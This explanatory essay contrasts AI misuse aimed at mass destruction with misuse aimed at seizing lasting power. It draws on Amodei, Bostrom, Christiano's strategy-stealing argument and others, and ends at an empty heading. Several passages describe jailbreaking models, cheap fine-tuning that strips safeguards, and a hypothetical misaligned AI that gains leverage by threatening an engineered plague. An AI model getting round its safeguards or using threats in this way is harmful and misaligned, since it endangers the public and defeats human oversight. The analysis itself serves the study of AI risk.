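# Destruction without domination: AI misuse that causes irreversible catastrophe but wins no lasting control

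## Two outcomes of misuse, and the terms used to tell them apart

AI misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI systems that do what their users ask. At the largest scale, writers on AI risk worry about two outcomes. Power-seizing misuse gives a person, group or state lasting control over everyone else. Destructive misuse causes mass death or collapse without giving the perpetrator lasting control. Many discussions call both "misuse", although different people would attempt them and different safeguards would stop them.

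In the first case, a head of government's state owns the most capable AI systems in the world. He uses them to read every message in the country and list his opponents. Soldiers might refuse an order to fire on a crowd, so he replaces them with armed drones. Other governments have nothing comparable and submit to him one after another. After some years, no army, court or electorate anywhere can remove him. Most people are still alive, but they and their descendants live under a government they cannot change.

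Suppose a dozen people who belong to no government want to kill as many others as possible. An AI system makes up for the training they lack, and they release a pathogen that causes a pandemic and kills hundreds of millions. The group gains no territory and commands nobody. Its members are as likely as anyone else to catch the disease, and they will face trial if the survivors find them.

### Misuse, misalignment and domination

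In both stories the AI does as its users tell it, whereas a misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains the difference with a thought experiment in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks of advanced AI. He imagines that a country of about 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. If the country has hostile aims of its own, the danger is misalignment, which he includes under "autonomy risks". If it simply follows instructions, it is "essentially a country of mercenaries", and the danger depends on who hires it.

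Whether the AI obeys is only one way to sort the dangers. In a talk on *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that, for governance, both misuse and misalignment look radically different depending on the actor, and he treated a rogue AI as analogous to a concentration of power. On that view, the ruler in the first story has more in common with a rogue AI than with the dozen people in the second, even though his systems obey him perfectly.

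The ruler has a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. The holder could be a machine, a company or a state. How much advantage is enough depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because it may require a position that no existing or future attack can threaten. A group that sets out to kill most of humanity could succeed, and die in the attempt, without ever having a decisive strategic advantage.

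### How many dead, and for how long

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, and humanity may recover from it. Forecasters often set the threshold at the death of 10 per cent of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million people out of a world population of a little over eight billion. They sometimes count an event as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survive.

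Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which nobody ever recovers, or a tyranny that never ends. Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) defines it similarly, as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent blighting of its future potential for realizing value. Both definitions depend on whether the loss is permanent rather than on how many people die. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, but a worldwide dictatorship could, even if it killed comparatively few.

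For his own argument, Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction, at what he calls "civilizational devastation". This covers any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. He chose this threshold because he was weighing drastic remedies, including far heavier surveillance, and wanted to know how much harm would outweigh reasonable objections to them. He suggests that even people who are deeply suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. The economic criterion also covers cases that a death count would miss, such as a fifteen-year breakdown of trade and industry that kills few people directly.

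The same event can meet one threshold and not another. Suppose a pandemic kills 12 per cent of humanity in two years and the world economy returns to its old size within six years. That is a global catastrophe by the forecasters' rule, but it falls short of Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. On Ord's definition, it is existential only if the damage to humanity's future is permanent.

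Much of what people fear from destructive misuse falls below all of these thresholds. Amodei writes of a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". An attack that killed five million people would be one of the worst crimes in history, but its death toll would be less than a hundredth of the 10 per cent threshold. Thinking such an attack likely therefore doesn't commit someone to any view about existential risk.

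Whether the perpetrator ends up in control is separate from whether humanity can recover, so there are four possible cases. "Reversible" means that humanity as a whole can recover, even though the people who died cannot be brought back.

| | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Lasting control** | A regime rules the world for two generations with the help of AI surveillance, then falls, and free institutions return | The "global totalitarian dictatorship" that Amodei warns of, if nobody can ever overthrow it |
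| **No lasting control** | The cult Aum Shinrikyo releases nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and kills 14 people | A pandemic leaves too few survivors, or too poor a world, for civilization ever to recover |

The cell for lasting control and reversible harm is the hardest to fill, because permanent control makes the harm irreversible almost by definition. Only a long rule that eventually ends can go there. The Tokyo attack involved no AI, but it is the one case in the table that actually happened. Its cell would also include far larger events, such as a pandemic that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild. Both cases of irreversible harm are existential catastrophes, so a single figure for "existential risk from misuse" can include both, and readers can't tell from it how much of the risk is dictatorship and how much is plague. Some cases fit no cell cleanly, such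 as a group that threatens mass destruction to extort obedience.

### Who drew the distinction

Fear of destruction by people with no hope of ruling is older than today's AI systems. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, expressed it in a well-known *Wired* article in April 2000, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) pointed out that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, or at least large-scale programmes. He expected that misusing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would take only knowledge. He also thought the products of these technologies could amplify their effects by copying themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He called the result "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

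The same essay describes the other outcome in a passage Joy took from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and "Unabomber" whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Kaczynski imagined a future in which machines do all the work and people still control them, but only a "tiny elite" controls the large systems. That elite would have more control over everyone else and no further need of their labour. If it was ruthless, he wrote, it might simply exterminate them. Joy was uncomfortable to find some merit in this reasoning. He also remarked that humanity was lucky Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist. Kaczynski represented both dangers, since he theorised about domination and was himself an extreme individual, but Joy did not sort the two into kinds.

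Bostrom made Joy's worry more precise in 2019. He imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, and used it to introduce the "Type-1 vulnerability". This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, with policing and global governance as limited as they are now, the "apocalyptic residual" (the few actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them) makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology, the less easy it has to be to use. A weapon that destroys a city block would have to be within almost anyone's reach for the world to be vulnerable in this sense, but one that devastates a continent could be harder to make.

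The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described the two outcomes as rival meanings of "AI misuse" in a comment from about October or November 2024. It appeared on *Buck's Shortform*, a page of brief posts he had opened on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019. One meaning, he wrote, is the "democratization of offense-dominant capabilities", in which people who are now weak gain the means to do enormous harm. His standard example is terrorists who use AI to design biological weapons beyond their present skill. Aum Shinrikyo, he noted, made a serious effort to produce such weapons and failed. The qualifier "offense-dominant" is important because, he argued, the spread of dangerous abilities would not be a huge problem if AI strengthened defenders as much as attackers. His claim therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how the resources needed for a successful attack compare with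 those needed to prevent it or limit its damage.

The other meaning is concentration of power, in which AI gives already powerful people far more power over everyone else. Shlegeris's examples are government leaders who use AI to stage a coup from within and install a permanent totalitarian regime, and an AI company CEO who becomes dictator of the world.

Shlegeris separated the two because they call for different safeguards. Against weak attackers, a developer can train its models to refuse dangerous requests, even from users who work hard to trick them, and can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Neither measure does much to stop a chief executive who wants to use the company's own model, or a government that expropriates it. For these cases he proposed more transparency about what AI companies are doing, to make it harder for a small conspiracy to seize power unnoticed,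 and computer security against thieves and insiders. He complained that many people work only on the first kind of safeguard but talk as if it dealt with misuse in general. He warned that this confusion could lead to too much investment in preventing misuse by terrorists, which he called "the less concerning risk".

Two replies complicate Shlegeris's division of safeguards. A commenter called jbash objected that the people most likely to misuse a powerful AI will already have full authority to use it, so no security measure can stop them. Shlegeris agreed and added the point to his comment. It makes refusals seem even less useful against powerful misusers, since whoever is in charge can order a model without them. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued that an ordinary commercial model would probably refuse to help its own chief executive with an egregious takeover. The executive would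 then need a version without those refusals, and a company can put procedures around access to such versions. Roger conceded that refusals are close to useless against more routine abuses, such as heavier surveillance of dissidents. By his argument, refusals can still help prevent a seizure of power if someone other than the would-be dictator controls access to the unrestricted model.

Amodei drew the same distinction a little over a year later, in an essay published on 26 January 2026 that reached a far wider public. The next day, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Besides autonomy risks, economic disruption and indirect effects, Amodei lists "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate risks. Misuse for destruction involves individuals and small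 organizations who hire a small part of his imagined country of geniuses, while misuse for seizing power involves those who own all or much of it. For the second group he names, in order, the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that compete in AI, undemocratic states with large datacenters, and AI companies. He says people should worry more about the seizure of power than about destruction, "likely substantially more so".

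He explains in a footnote why he pairs large actors with power and small ones with destruction. To seize power, an actor has to amass enough strength to overcome everyone else, so the actors to watch are the strongest and those closest to the technology. People with very little power can cause destruction wherever an attack is much easier to carry out than to defend against. Defenders then have to guard against the most numerous threats, which are likely to be small.

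The pairing is a sensible guide to where most of the danger lies, but it can't serve as a definition. A state could release a pandemic, lose control of it and rule nothing afterwards. Judged by its outcome, that attack is destructive misuse, whatever the size of the actor. Amodei acknowledges in another footnote that states are a worry and defers them to his discussion of seizing power. There he treats them almost entirely as seekers of control, so his scheme has no real place for a state that merely destroys.

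Shlegeris and Amodei agree on which kind of misuse is worse, but neither quantifies the comparison. Amodei warns early in his essay that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He ranks the two kinds by how much they worry him, and a person can worry more about a permanent dictatorship than about a plague while thinking the plague more likely.

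## What capable defenders can prevent, and why destruction is different

One reason to worry less about misuse is that attackers won't be the only people with advanced AI. Governments, hospitals, companies and police forces will have it too, and they vastly outnumber the people who want to rule or destroy the world. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) considers this argument by imagining a doomsday cultist who asks an artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a deadly virus. An ASI is an AI that outperforms humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. Of the objections a sceptic might raise, Nielsen rates highest the one that humanity would stop the cult by other means, such as controls on laboratory equipment, screening of genetic orders and police work, and that "we'll have ASI to help us too!"

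Nielsen raises this reply in order to answer it, and his sceptic relies mainly on ordinary institutions with better tools. A more precise version can draw on research into whether a hostile, misaligned AI could outgrow humans who have aligned AI of their own. Replacing the hostile AI with a human who misuses AI gives the following reconstructed argument.

1. Many people and institutions have AI systems that follow their intentions and are about as capable as the misuser's. They are the aligned defenders.
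2. Defenders with similar resources can use any strategy the misuser uses to gain influence, and use it as effectively.
3. Actors with equally good strategies gain influence in proportion to the resources they start with.
4. The defenders start with nearly all the resources.
5. The misuser therefore ends up with a small share of influence and cannot dominate everyone else.
6. So people who misuse AI will not cause an existential catastrophe.

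The first five steps are about who ends up with power. The sixth follows from them only if we assume that anyone too weak to dominate the world is too weak to ruin it.

### How a majority protects itself by copying

The second step is the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano named in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans split into 99 groups, each as well equipped as the AI, and each group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence. All 100 parties then do equally well, so the humans can expect 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

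In the strategy-stealing assumption, "stealing" a strategy means copying it. If an unaligned AI gets rich by running a certain kind of business, an aligned AI can run the same kind of business and keep what it earns. Christiano makes the assumption about "flexible" influence, which people can acquire now and decide how to use later. He thinks flexibility matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

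The researcher Jessica Taylor's earlier post, *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, gives the mathematics behind the example. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the players then receive shares of a prize. No share can be negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows.

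Taylor proves that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. For *k* = 100, the proof takes four steps:

- Divide the majority into 99 groups, each the same size as the minority.
- Let each group follow the minority's strategy, making any random choices independently of the others.
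- Because the game is symmetric, all 100 groups expect the same share.
- The shares add up to 1, so each group expects one hundredth, and the majority expects 99 hundredths in total.

The majority can copy the minority only if it knows what the minority is doing. Taylor also notes that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as an actor's location, so the majority has to work out how the minority turns circumstances into a plan. She doesn't find it obvious how to do that. A commenter added that the guarantee can't be improved, because in some games a coalition of almost two-thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize.

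Christiano calls the assumption a good enough approximation to act on, though he doesn't claim it is strictly true, and he recommends studying the ways it could fail. On the Alignment Forum's copy of the post, 23 readers recorded a probability that the approximation is good enough, and most thought it probably wasn't. Their answers range from 5 to 75 per cent, with a median of 28. These readers are a self-selected group, and their figures measure only opinion.

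### Threats and destruction on Christiano's list

Christiano lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure to align AI at all, since humans without an obedient superhuman system can't copy a strategy that requires one. Others concern persuasion, institutions with their own agendas, and values that drift from one generation to the next, and three of the eleven involve destruction.

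Under "human fragility", he considers an AI that cares only about making paperclips. It could gain an advantage over humans by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they depend on, because humans couldn't make the same threat in return. He adds that machines also depend on complex infrastructure, so the advantage might lie with the humans. A human misuser would have the AI's advantage only if they didn't mind dying, because the plague could kill them too.

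Another entry deals with bargaining. Suppose 99 per cent of agents share one set of values and 1 per cent hold another. The small group may be able to bid for control by threatening to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The large group can't make the same threat, because it would be threatening to destroy what it already owns. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, though he "could imagine it being a big deal".

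Under "recklessness", he discusses actors who don't care whether the world survives and can therefore adopt risky but productive strategies that cautious people avoid. He thinks they pose a smaller extinction risk than people who try to kill everyone, because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone, but he doesn't think the difference in numbers is large enough to change the comparison. He mentions deliberate attempts only in passing and doesn't give them their own entry.

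The omission makes sense because Christiano's list was meant to cover ways a minority could end up with more than its share of influence, and someone who only destroys ends up with none. He writes that human decisions mostly affect the long-term future by changing how much weight different preferences get, and he covers destructive misuse only with a bracketed addition, "or by causing extinction".

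### Where copying fails against a bid for control

The argument fails even against a would-be dictator if his lead is large enough. Amodei asks what would happen if one country's military owned his entire "country of geniuses", which thinks ten times as fast as humans, and no other country had an equivalent. He finds it hard to see how the others could defend themselves, and compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. Mice can't use human strategies, however many mice there are. In Taylor's terms, the game is no longer symmetric, because one player can take actions that the others cannot.

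A lead of that size could grow from a much smaller one. Amodei reported in January 2026 that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and already speeding up work on the next generation of systems. If each generation helps build the next, a developer with a few months' lead may pull further ahead, while its rivals copy strategies that are already out of date.

The argument also fails if the misuser already controls the strongest systems. Taylor's guarantee applies to whichever side has the majority, whatever its intentions. A government with 60 per cent of the world's AI capacity could copy everyone else's strategies and expect at least half of the prize, and she shows that in some games a majority can take almost all of it. Most of the world's population could oppose that government and still be unprotected if they had no say over the most capable systems. The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum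 and Leonard Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that designers can adapt a model's goals as they please, and that a dictator or a malevolent company may be able to coerce them.

Differences in dedication matter less than they might seem. Christiano considers a hostile AI that has 1 per cent of resources and spends all of them on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI could then end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. A fanatical faction might gain a similar advantage over people who also devote resources to family and leisure, but 10 per cent is far short of control of the world.

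The argument works best against small groups with ordinary access to AI. A dozen people who rent the same systems as everyone else have almost no chance of ruling the world. But Shlegeris and Amodei fear destruction from these same groups, and the failure of a takeover may not matter for such groups.

### Copying a destroyer gains nothing

Suppose everything people value, such as lives, wealth and working institutions, is divided into 100 units, and 100 equal groups own one unit each. In a contest for control, one hostile group finds a way to win units from the others. The other 99 copy it, and the gains and losses cancel out, so the hostile group still expects to own one unit and the defenders still expect to own 99 between them.

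Now suppose the hostile group wants only to destroy. Its attack halves what every group owns, including its own unit, and it measures its success by the number of units it wipes out. In the last row below, the other groups spend 9 of their 99 units on protection that stops nine attacks out of ten. All figures are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Units left to the 99 groups | Units lost to attacks |
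|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 99 | 0 |
| The destroyer attacks and the others do nothing | 49.5 | 50 |
| The destroyer attacks and one other group copies the attack | 24.75 | 75 |
| The 99 groups pay for protection, and the destroyer attacks | 85.5 on average | about 4.6 on average |

Copying makes the defenders poorer and brings the destroyer closer to its goal. If all 99 groups copied the attack, 100 successive halvings would leave practically nothing. In each of the first three rows, the 99 groups own exactly 99 per cent of whatever is left, which is the share the theorem guarantees. But that share does them little good, because the theorem assumes a fixed total and the attack shrinks the total.

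How much protection helps here depends on how many units it uses and how reliably it works. If it uses 9 units and stops a fraction *p* of attacks, the defenders expect to keep 45 × (1 + *p*) units, against 49.5 if they do nothing, so it is worthwhile if it stops more than one attack in ten. If it used 60 units, even perfect protection would leave them with only 39, and they would do better to accept the attack. The ratio of 99 to 1 does not determine which of these cases is the real one.

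In a contest for control, influence is roughly proportional to resources, so an actor with a tenth as much money can expect about a tenth as much power. But a destructive attack takes a certain amount of money, and anyone who has it can do the full damage, however rich the victims are. Nielsen calls the extreme case a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use and could end humanity, or kill more than, say, 90 per cent of it. He says nobody yet knows of one, and he considers it an open question whether any exists.

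Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), a commentary on Bostrom's paper, illustrates how far the price of an attack might fall. The energy released by a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Most of the expense must therefore have come from the difficulty of releasing the energy. Nielsen concludes that nobody could have known in advance that the weapon would be so hard to make. An AI that finds easier methods would lower the price of an attack without giving the attacker a larger share of the world's resources.

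A power-seeker also has to hold on to what he wins, which gives defenders many chances to learn from early defeats and copy what worked. A destroyer needs only one success, so defenders who stop one attempt still have to stop the next. Once he succeeds, he has nothing to hold. The survivors may rebuild, which matters enormously to them, but it takes nothing back from the attacker.

Deterrence is weaker too. A ruler wants to live and to govern, so a credible threat to his life or regime gives him a reason to hold back. Such threats are less effective against the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Nielsen says some of these groups intended to die with everyone else, while others expected to be among a chosen few who would survive and build a better world. Threatening to kill people won't deter them if they already plan to die. Those who expect to survive have something to lose, but they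 may not believe that anyone can take it from them. A state is easier to deter because it has cities and a population to lose and its enemies know where to find it, but deterring it still depends on the victims being able to tell who attacked them.

Finally, copying takes time. An actor who gathers money, allies and computing power over several years gives defenders time to notice and respond. The first sign of a biological attack, however, could be people falling ill. Amodei expects that in most cases much of the damage will be done before a response is possible. Even defenders who understood the attack perfectly by then would be too late to prevent it.

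### Protection instead of parity

Defenders can still refuse to help an attacker, police potential attackers, detect an attack early, block its spread and treat its victims. More generally, Christiano says at the end of his post that in practice "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", without doing the same thing itself.

The argument is much more convincing as a claim that people with most of the world's resources, and AI systems as good as the attacker's, can make a successful attack unlikely and limit the harm if one succeeds. Their greater wealth matters again because they can spend it on protection. They also have more allies than they would against a dictator. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but he sees some chance of global restraint on biological weapons, since "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks."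 A regime willing to dominate its neighbours still has good reason to help them catch a cult that plans a pandemic.

But this depends on the offence-defence balance, and having AI as good as the attacker's doesn't settle that. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance changes when both sides invest more. They used contest success functions, which are formulas for each side's chance of winning given what both sides invest. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws, increases in investment by both sides help the attacker when spending is low and the defender once it is high enough, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

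A small calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability *p*. The defenders repair every flaw they find, so the attackers can use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed, an average of 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attackers can use, on average |
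|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 9 |
| 99 per cent | 1 |

The two sides are equally good in every row, yet the attackers do nearly three times as well at 50 per cent as at 10 per cent, before their success falls almost to nothing at higher percentages. Better AI on both sides could therefore make the world more dangerous before it makes it safer. An attacker who needs only one flaw to do enormous harm would still have a fair chance of success at 99 per cent. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that scaling effects like these may help explain how AI will affect security where it does more of what people already do. Their two examples don't show what would happen in a pandemic, where a defender can't repair a weakness once and copy the repair to everyone at no cost.

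Amodei draws a similar contrast between cyber and biological attacks. He expects cyberattacks that use AI to become a serious and unprecedented threat, but he sees "at least some hope" that defence could keep up with them, and ideally outpace them, if people invest in it properly. He expects much less of defence against biological attacks, because a disease spreads by itself, while people must organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge populations very quickly.

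Both are the judgements of someone who runs an AI company, and he supports neither with a model or a measurement. But he gives a good reason for the difference, and it counts against his hope that defence will prevail in general. He also considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people, and certainly not on the scale of biological attacks, so defence looks most promising where destructive misuse would probably kill the fewest people.

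Amodei puts prevention first because he doubts that a response could come in time. Anthropic trains its models to refuse help with biological weapons, but he concedes that "all models can be jailbroken", meaning users can trick them into breaking their rules. Since mid-2025 the company has therefore also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous output. In some models these account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. That cost gives competitors a reason to do without them, and he wants government rules partly because voluntary restraint may not last. He also supports compulsory screening of orders for custom genetic material, citing an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing a dangerous pathogen's sequence.

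He also wants better outbreak monitoring, cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and faster vaccines, and he thinks future technology could conceivably give defenders the advantage. The suppliers that failed to screen their orders illustrate a more immediate problem. Defenders can own nearly everything and still fail to take a cheap precaution, because no single company or government has enough reason to pay for it.

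Nielsen accepts that this kind of defence has a good record. Societies have usually allowed new technologies and dealt with problems as they appeared. He cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer. Nielsen expects the same approach to work well for AI in the short term, but it depends on abilities growing slowly enough for institutions to adapt. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. If informed people can be that wrong about a weapon their own government is building, institutions may not get the series of small warnings they need. Nielsen adds that some simple weapons may have no defence.

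He also rejects the idea that policing the few people who want to end the world would be enough. Many more people want the power to dominate others, and he expects them to compete for ever more dangerous capabilities. A cult wouldn't have to invent its own weapon, because states and companies with no wish to use it might already have developed most of it. The large coalition against destruction is therefore less reassuring, because although all its members want to prevent a pandemic, some may also want to own the means of causing one.

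### What alignment leaves in place

The aligned-defender argument begins with AI systems that follow their users' intentions. These systems make defenders effective, but they could do the same for attackers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. A misaligned AGI might take over the world by itself, but they argue that an aligned one would let the people who control it subjugate everyone else, because people can rely on a system to carry out their plans only if they can steer it.

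They don't think this follows from the meaning of "alignment". If an AGI were aligned with the goals of everyone whose interests count morally, there would be nobody outside that group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so developers might achieve enough of it to prevent a takeover without making the system a reliable weapon. It can also be static, matching users' present goals, or dynamic, adjusting when those goals change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to someone with a long and complicated plan, including a criminal one.

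The techniques that developers use in practice give more cause for concern. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. This makes the model more helpful and honest, which also makes it a better source of dangerous information. Training it to be harmless reduces this risk, but a small amount of additional training can undo that. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power, but the same technique can produce the opposite effects.

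They mostly discuss misuse catastrophe in terms of domination, but they turn to destruction when they consider ordinary users. Groups of very capable people could already do massive damage with biological weapons, so an AGI would by definition be able to as well. If users can still get around its safeguards, they think "catastrophic misuse by some ill-motivated actor eventually seems likely". That judgement is based on how many people would have access and how well the safeguards would hold. The restated argument depends on how often defenders would stop an attacker who had obtained help, which this judgement doesn't cover.

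An AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse might itself be a defender. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that it would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But developers may not want such a system. Customers prefer an assistant that does what they ask, and some safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct it from outside. A thief or a dictator can also redirect a corrigible system.

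The two philosophers call their conclusion speculative, and they don't recommend giving up on alignment. They think it might still be worth having even if it always increased the risk of misuse. They look for measures that reduce the risk of either misalignment or misuse without increasing the other. These might include slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments before a system's release, and working to make models behave reliably under attack.

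Nielsen is harsher. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power ASI would give to whoever uses it, and that companies can't keep every powerful system within safe limits. Armed forces won't accept a system that withholds dangerous truths, and neither will many people who build open-source software, so safeguards on one company's model do little to stop a cult that can use another. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

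He also believes that alignment research brings the danger closer. Human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped start an expensive race towards ASI. He fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong. This claim goes further than the rest of his case. Faster development is worse only if defence falls behind, and it speeds up vaccines and software repairs as well as weapons. His claim also depends on whether a recipe for ruin, or something close to one, exists.

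In a postscript from June 2025, Nielsen considers a historical objection to his own view. Somebody in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power might have predicted universal ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen agrees that better government helped a great deal, but thinks it foolish to assume that government will improve fast enough this time. On what people should do instead of alignment research, he writes, "I wish I knew." He advises favouring work that strengthens government and defence across society over work that makes AI companies more powerful.

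## Who would destroy without hoping to rule, and how often they might succeed

Defenders have a harder job when more people attack and when the attackers are more skilled. Four numbers matter: how many people or groups would cause mass death with nothing to gain from it, what share of them could do it, how often those people try, and how likely an attempt is to get past everything that might stop it.

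Suppose, for illustration, that 8,000 people are willing, that 1 per cent of them have the ability, and that one in ten of those makes an attempt each decade. The world then faces eight attempts a decade. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a successful attack happens about once every 125 years. AI could raise both ability and the chance of success, and it could lead to more attempts by making an attack look feasible. Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects ability, but they have little beyond argument and a few famous cases for estimating the other three numbers.

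### The apocalyptic residual

The figure of 8,000 comes from a remark by Bostrom, who finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment could deter. That would be at least 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. His estimate is not based on a survey. He reasons that human character and circumstances vary so much that almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, would be chosen by some small fraction of people. The possible motives he mentions include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

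Such people threaten civilization only if there is a Type-1 vulnerability for them to exploit. A more destructive technology can create one even if it is harder to use. Bostrom illustrates this with two imaginary teams of five semi-skilled people that each work for a year. The first team makes one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become a much greater threat, but most cities would probably escape, and he isn't sure that such a world would count as vulnerable. The second team, whose work is no easier, makes a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. He thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years in that case, because only one team anywhere has to succeed. A bomb that destroys one city could also bring down civilization if almost anyone could make it, since hundreds of people would each use one.

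Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of willing people would help much. He suggests that halving it might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need. If it could need anything from one attacker to a thousand, with each factor of ten equally likely, a thousand willing people would be enough in every case, and 500 would still be enough in about 90 per cent of cases. If the range runs from one to a million, and the number of willing people falls from a million to half a million, the figure is 95 per cent. The result depends on spreading the uncertainty so widely. If a technology was certain to need at least 600 attackers, losing 500 out of a thousand would remove the danger.

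He allows that motives matter more in one situation, when a dangerous technology at first requires special equipment and training, so that only people in certain laboratories can use it. For those few years, screening applicants for laboratory jobs more closely could noticeably reduce the risk and give governments time to prepare more lasting measures.

### Small chances, repeated many times

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with chance *s*, each fails with chance 1 − *s*, and all of them fail with chance (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

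| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | about 10 per cent | about 63 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | about 1 per cent | about 10 per cent | about 63 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | about 0.1 per cent | about 1 per cent | about 10 per cent |

If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of success, it is more likely than not that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, the risk of any success in 100 attempts is only about 1 per cent. When the total risk is small, it is roughly the number of attempts (*n*) times the chance that each succeeds (*s*), so halving either one roughly halves the risk.

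The historical record is too short to show which row is closest to the truth. If there had been 20 serious attempts to start a pandemic, each with a 14 per cent chance of success, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance that all 20 failed. The absence of a successful attack therefore doesn't prove that success is nearly impossible.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same known chance of success and that the result of one has no effect on the others. Real attackers may all depend on the same method. Suppose 100 groups use one method, and there is an even chance that it gives each of them a 2 per cent chance of success and an even chance that it never works at all. The average chance for each group is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one success falls from 63 to 43 per cent. Something similar would happen if many attackers used the same AI model,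 because one way around its safeguards could help all of them and one repair could stop them all.

Attempts also influence one another. Bostrom expects that after one such attack, people everywhere would see attacks of this kind as something a person might do. Amodei describes mass murder as a kind of grotesque fad. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and copied famous killers, while mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s. No change in technology explains the shift. A first biological attack, even a failed one, could lead to a wave of others. It would also put police, laboratories and AI companies on their guard, which should make each later attempt less likely to succeed. The balance between these effects matters much less if the first successful attack kills billions.

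### Skill, motive and patience

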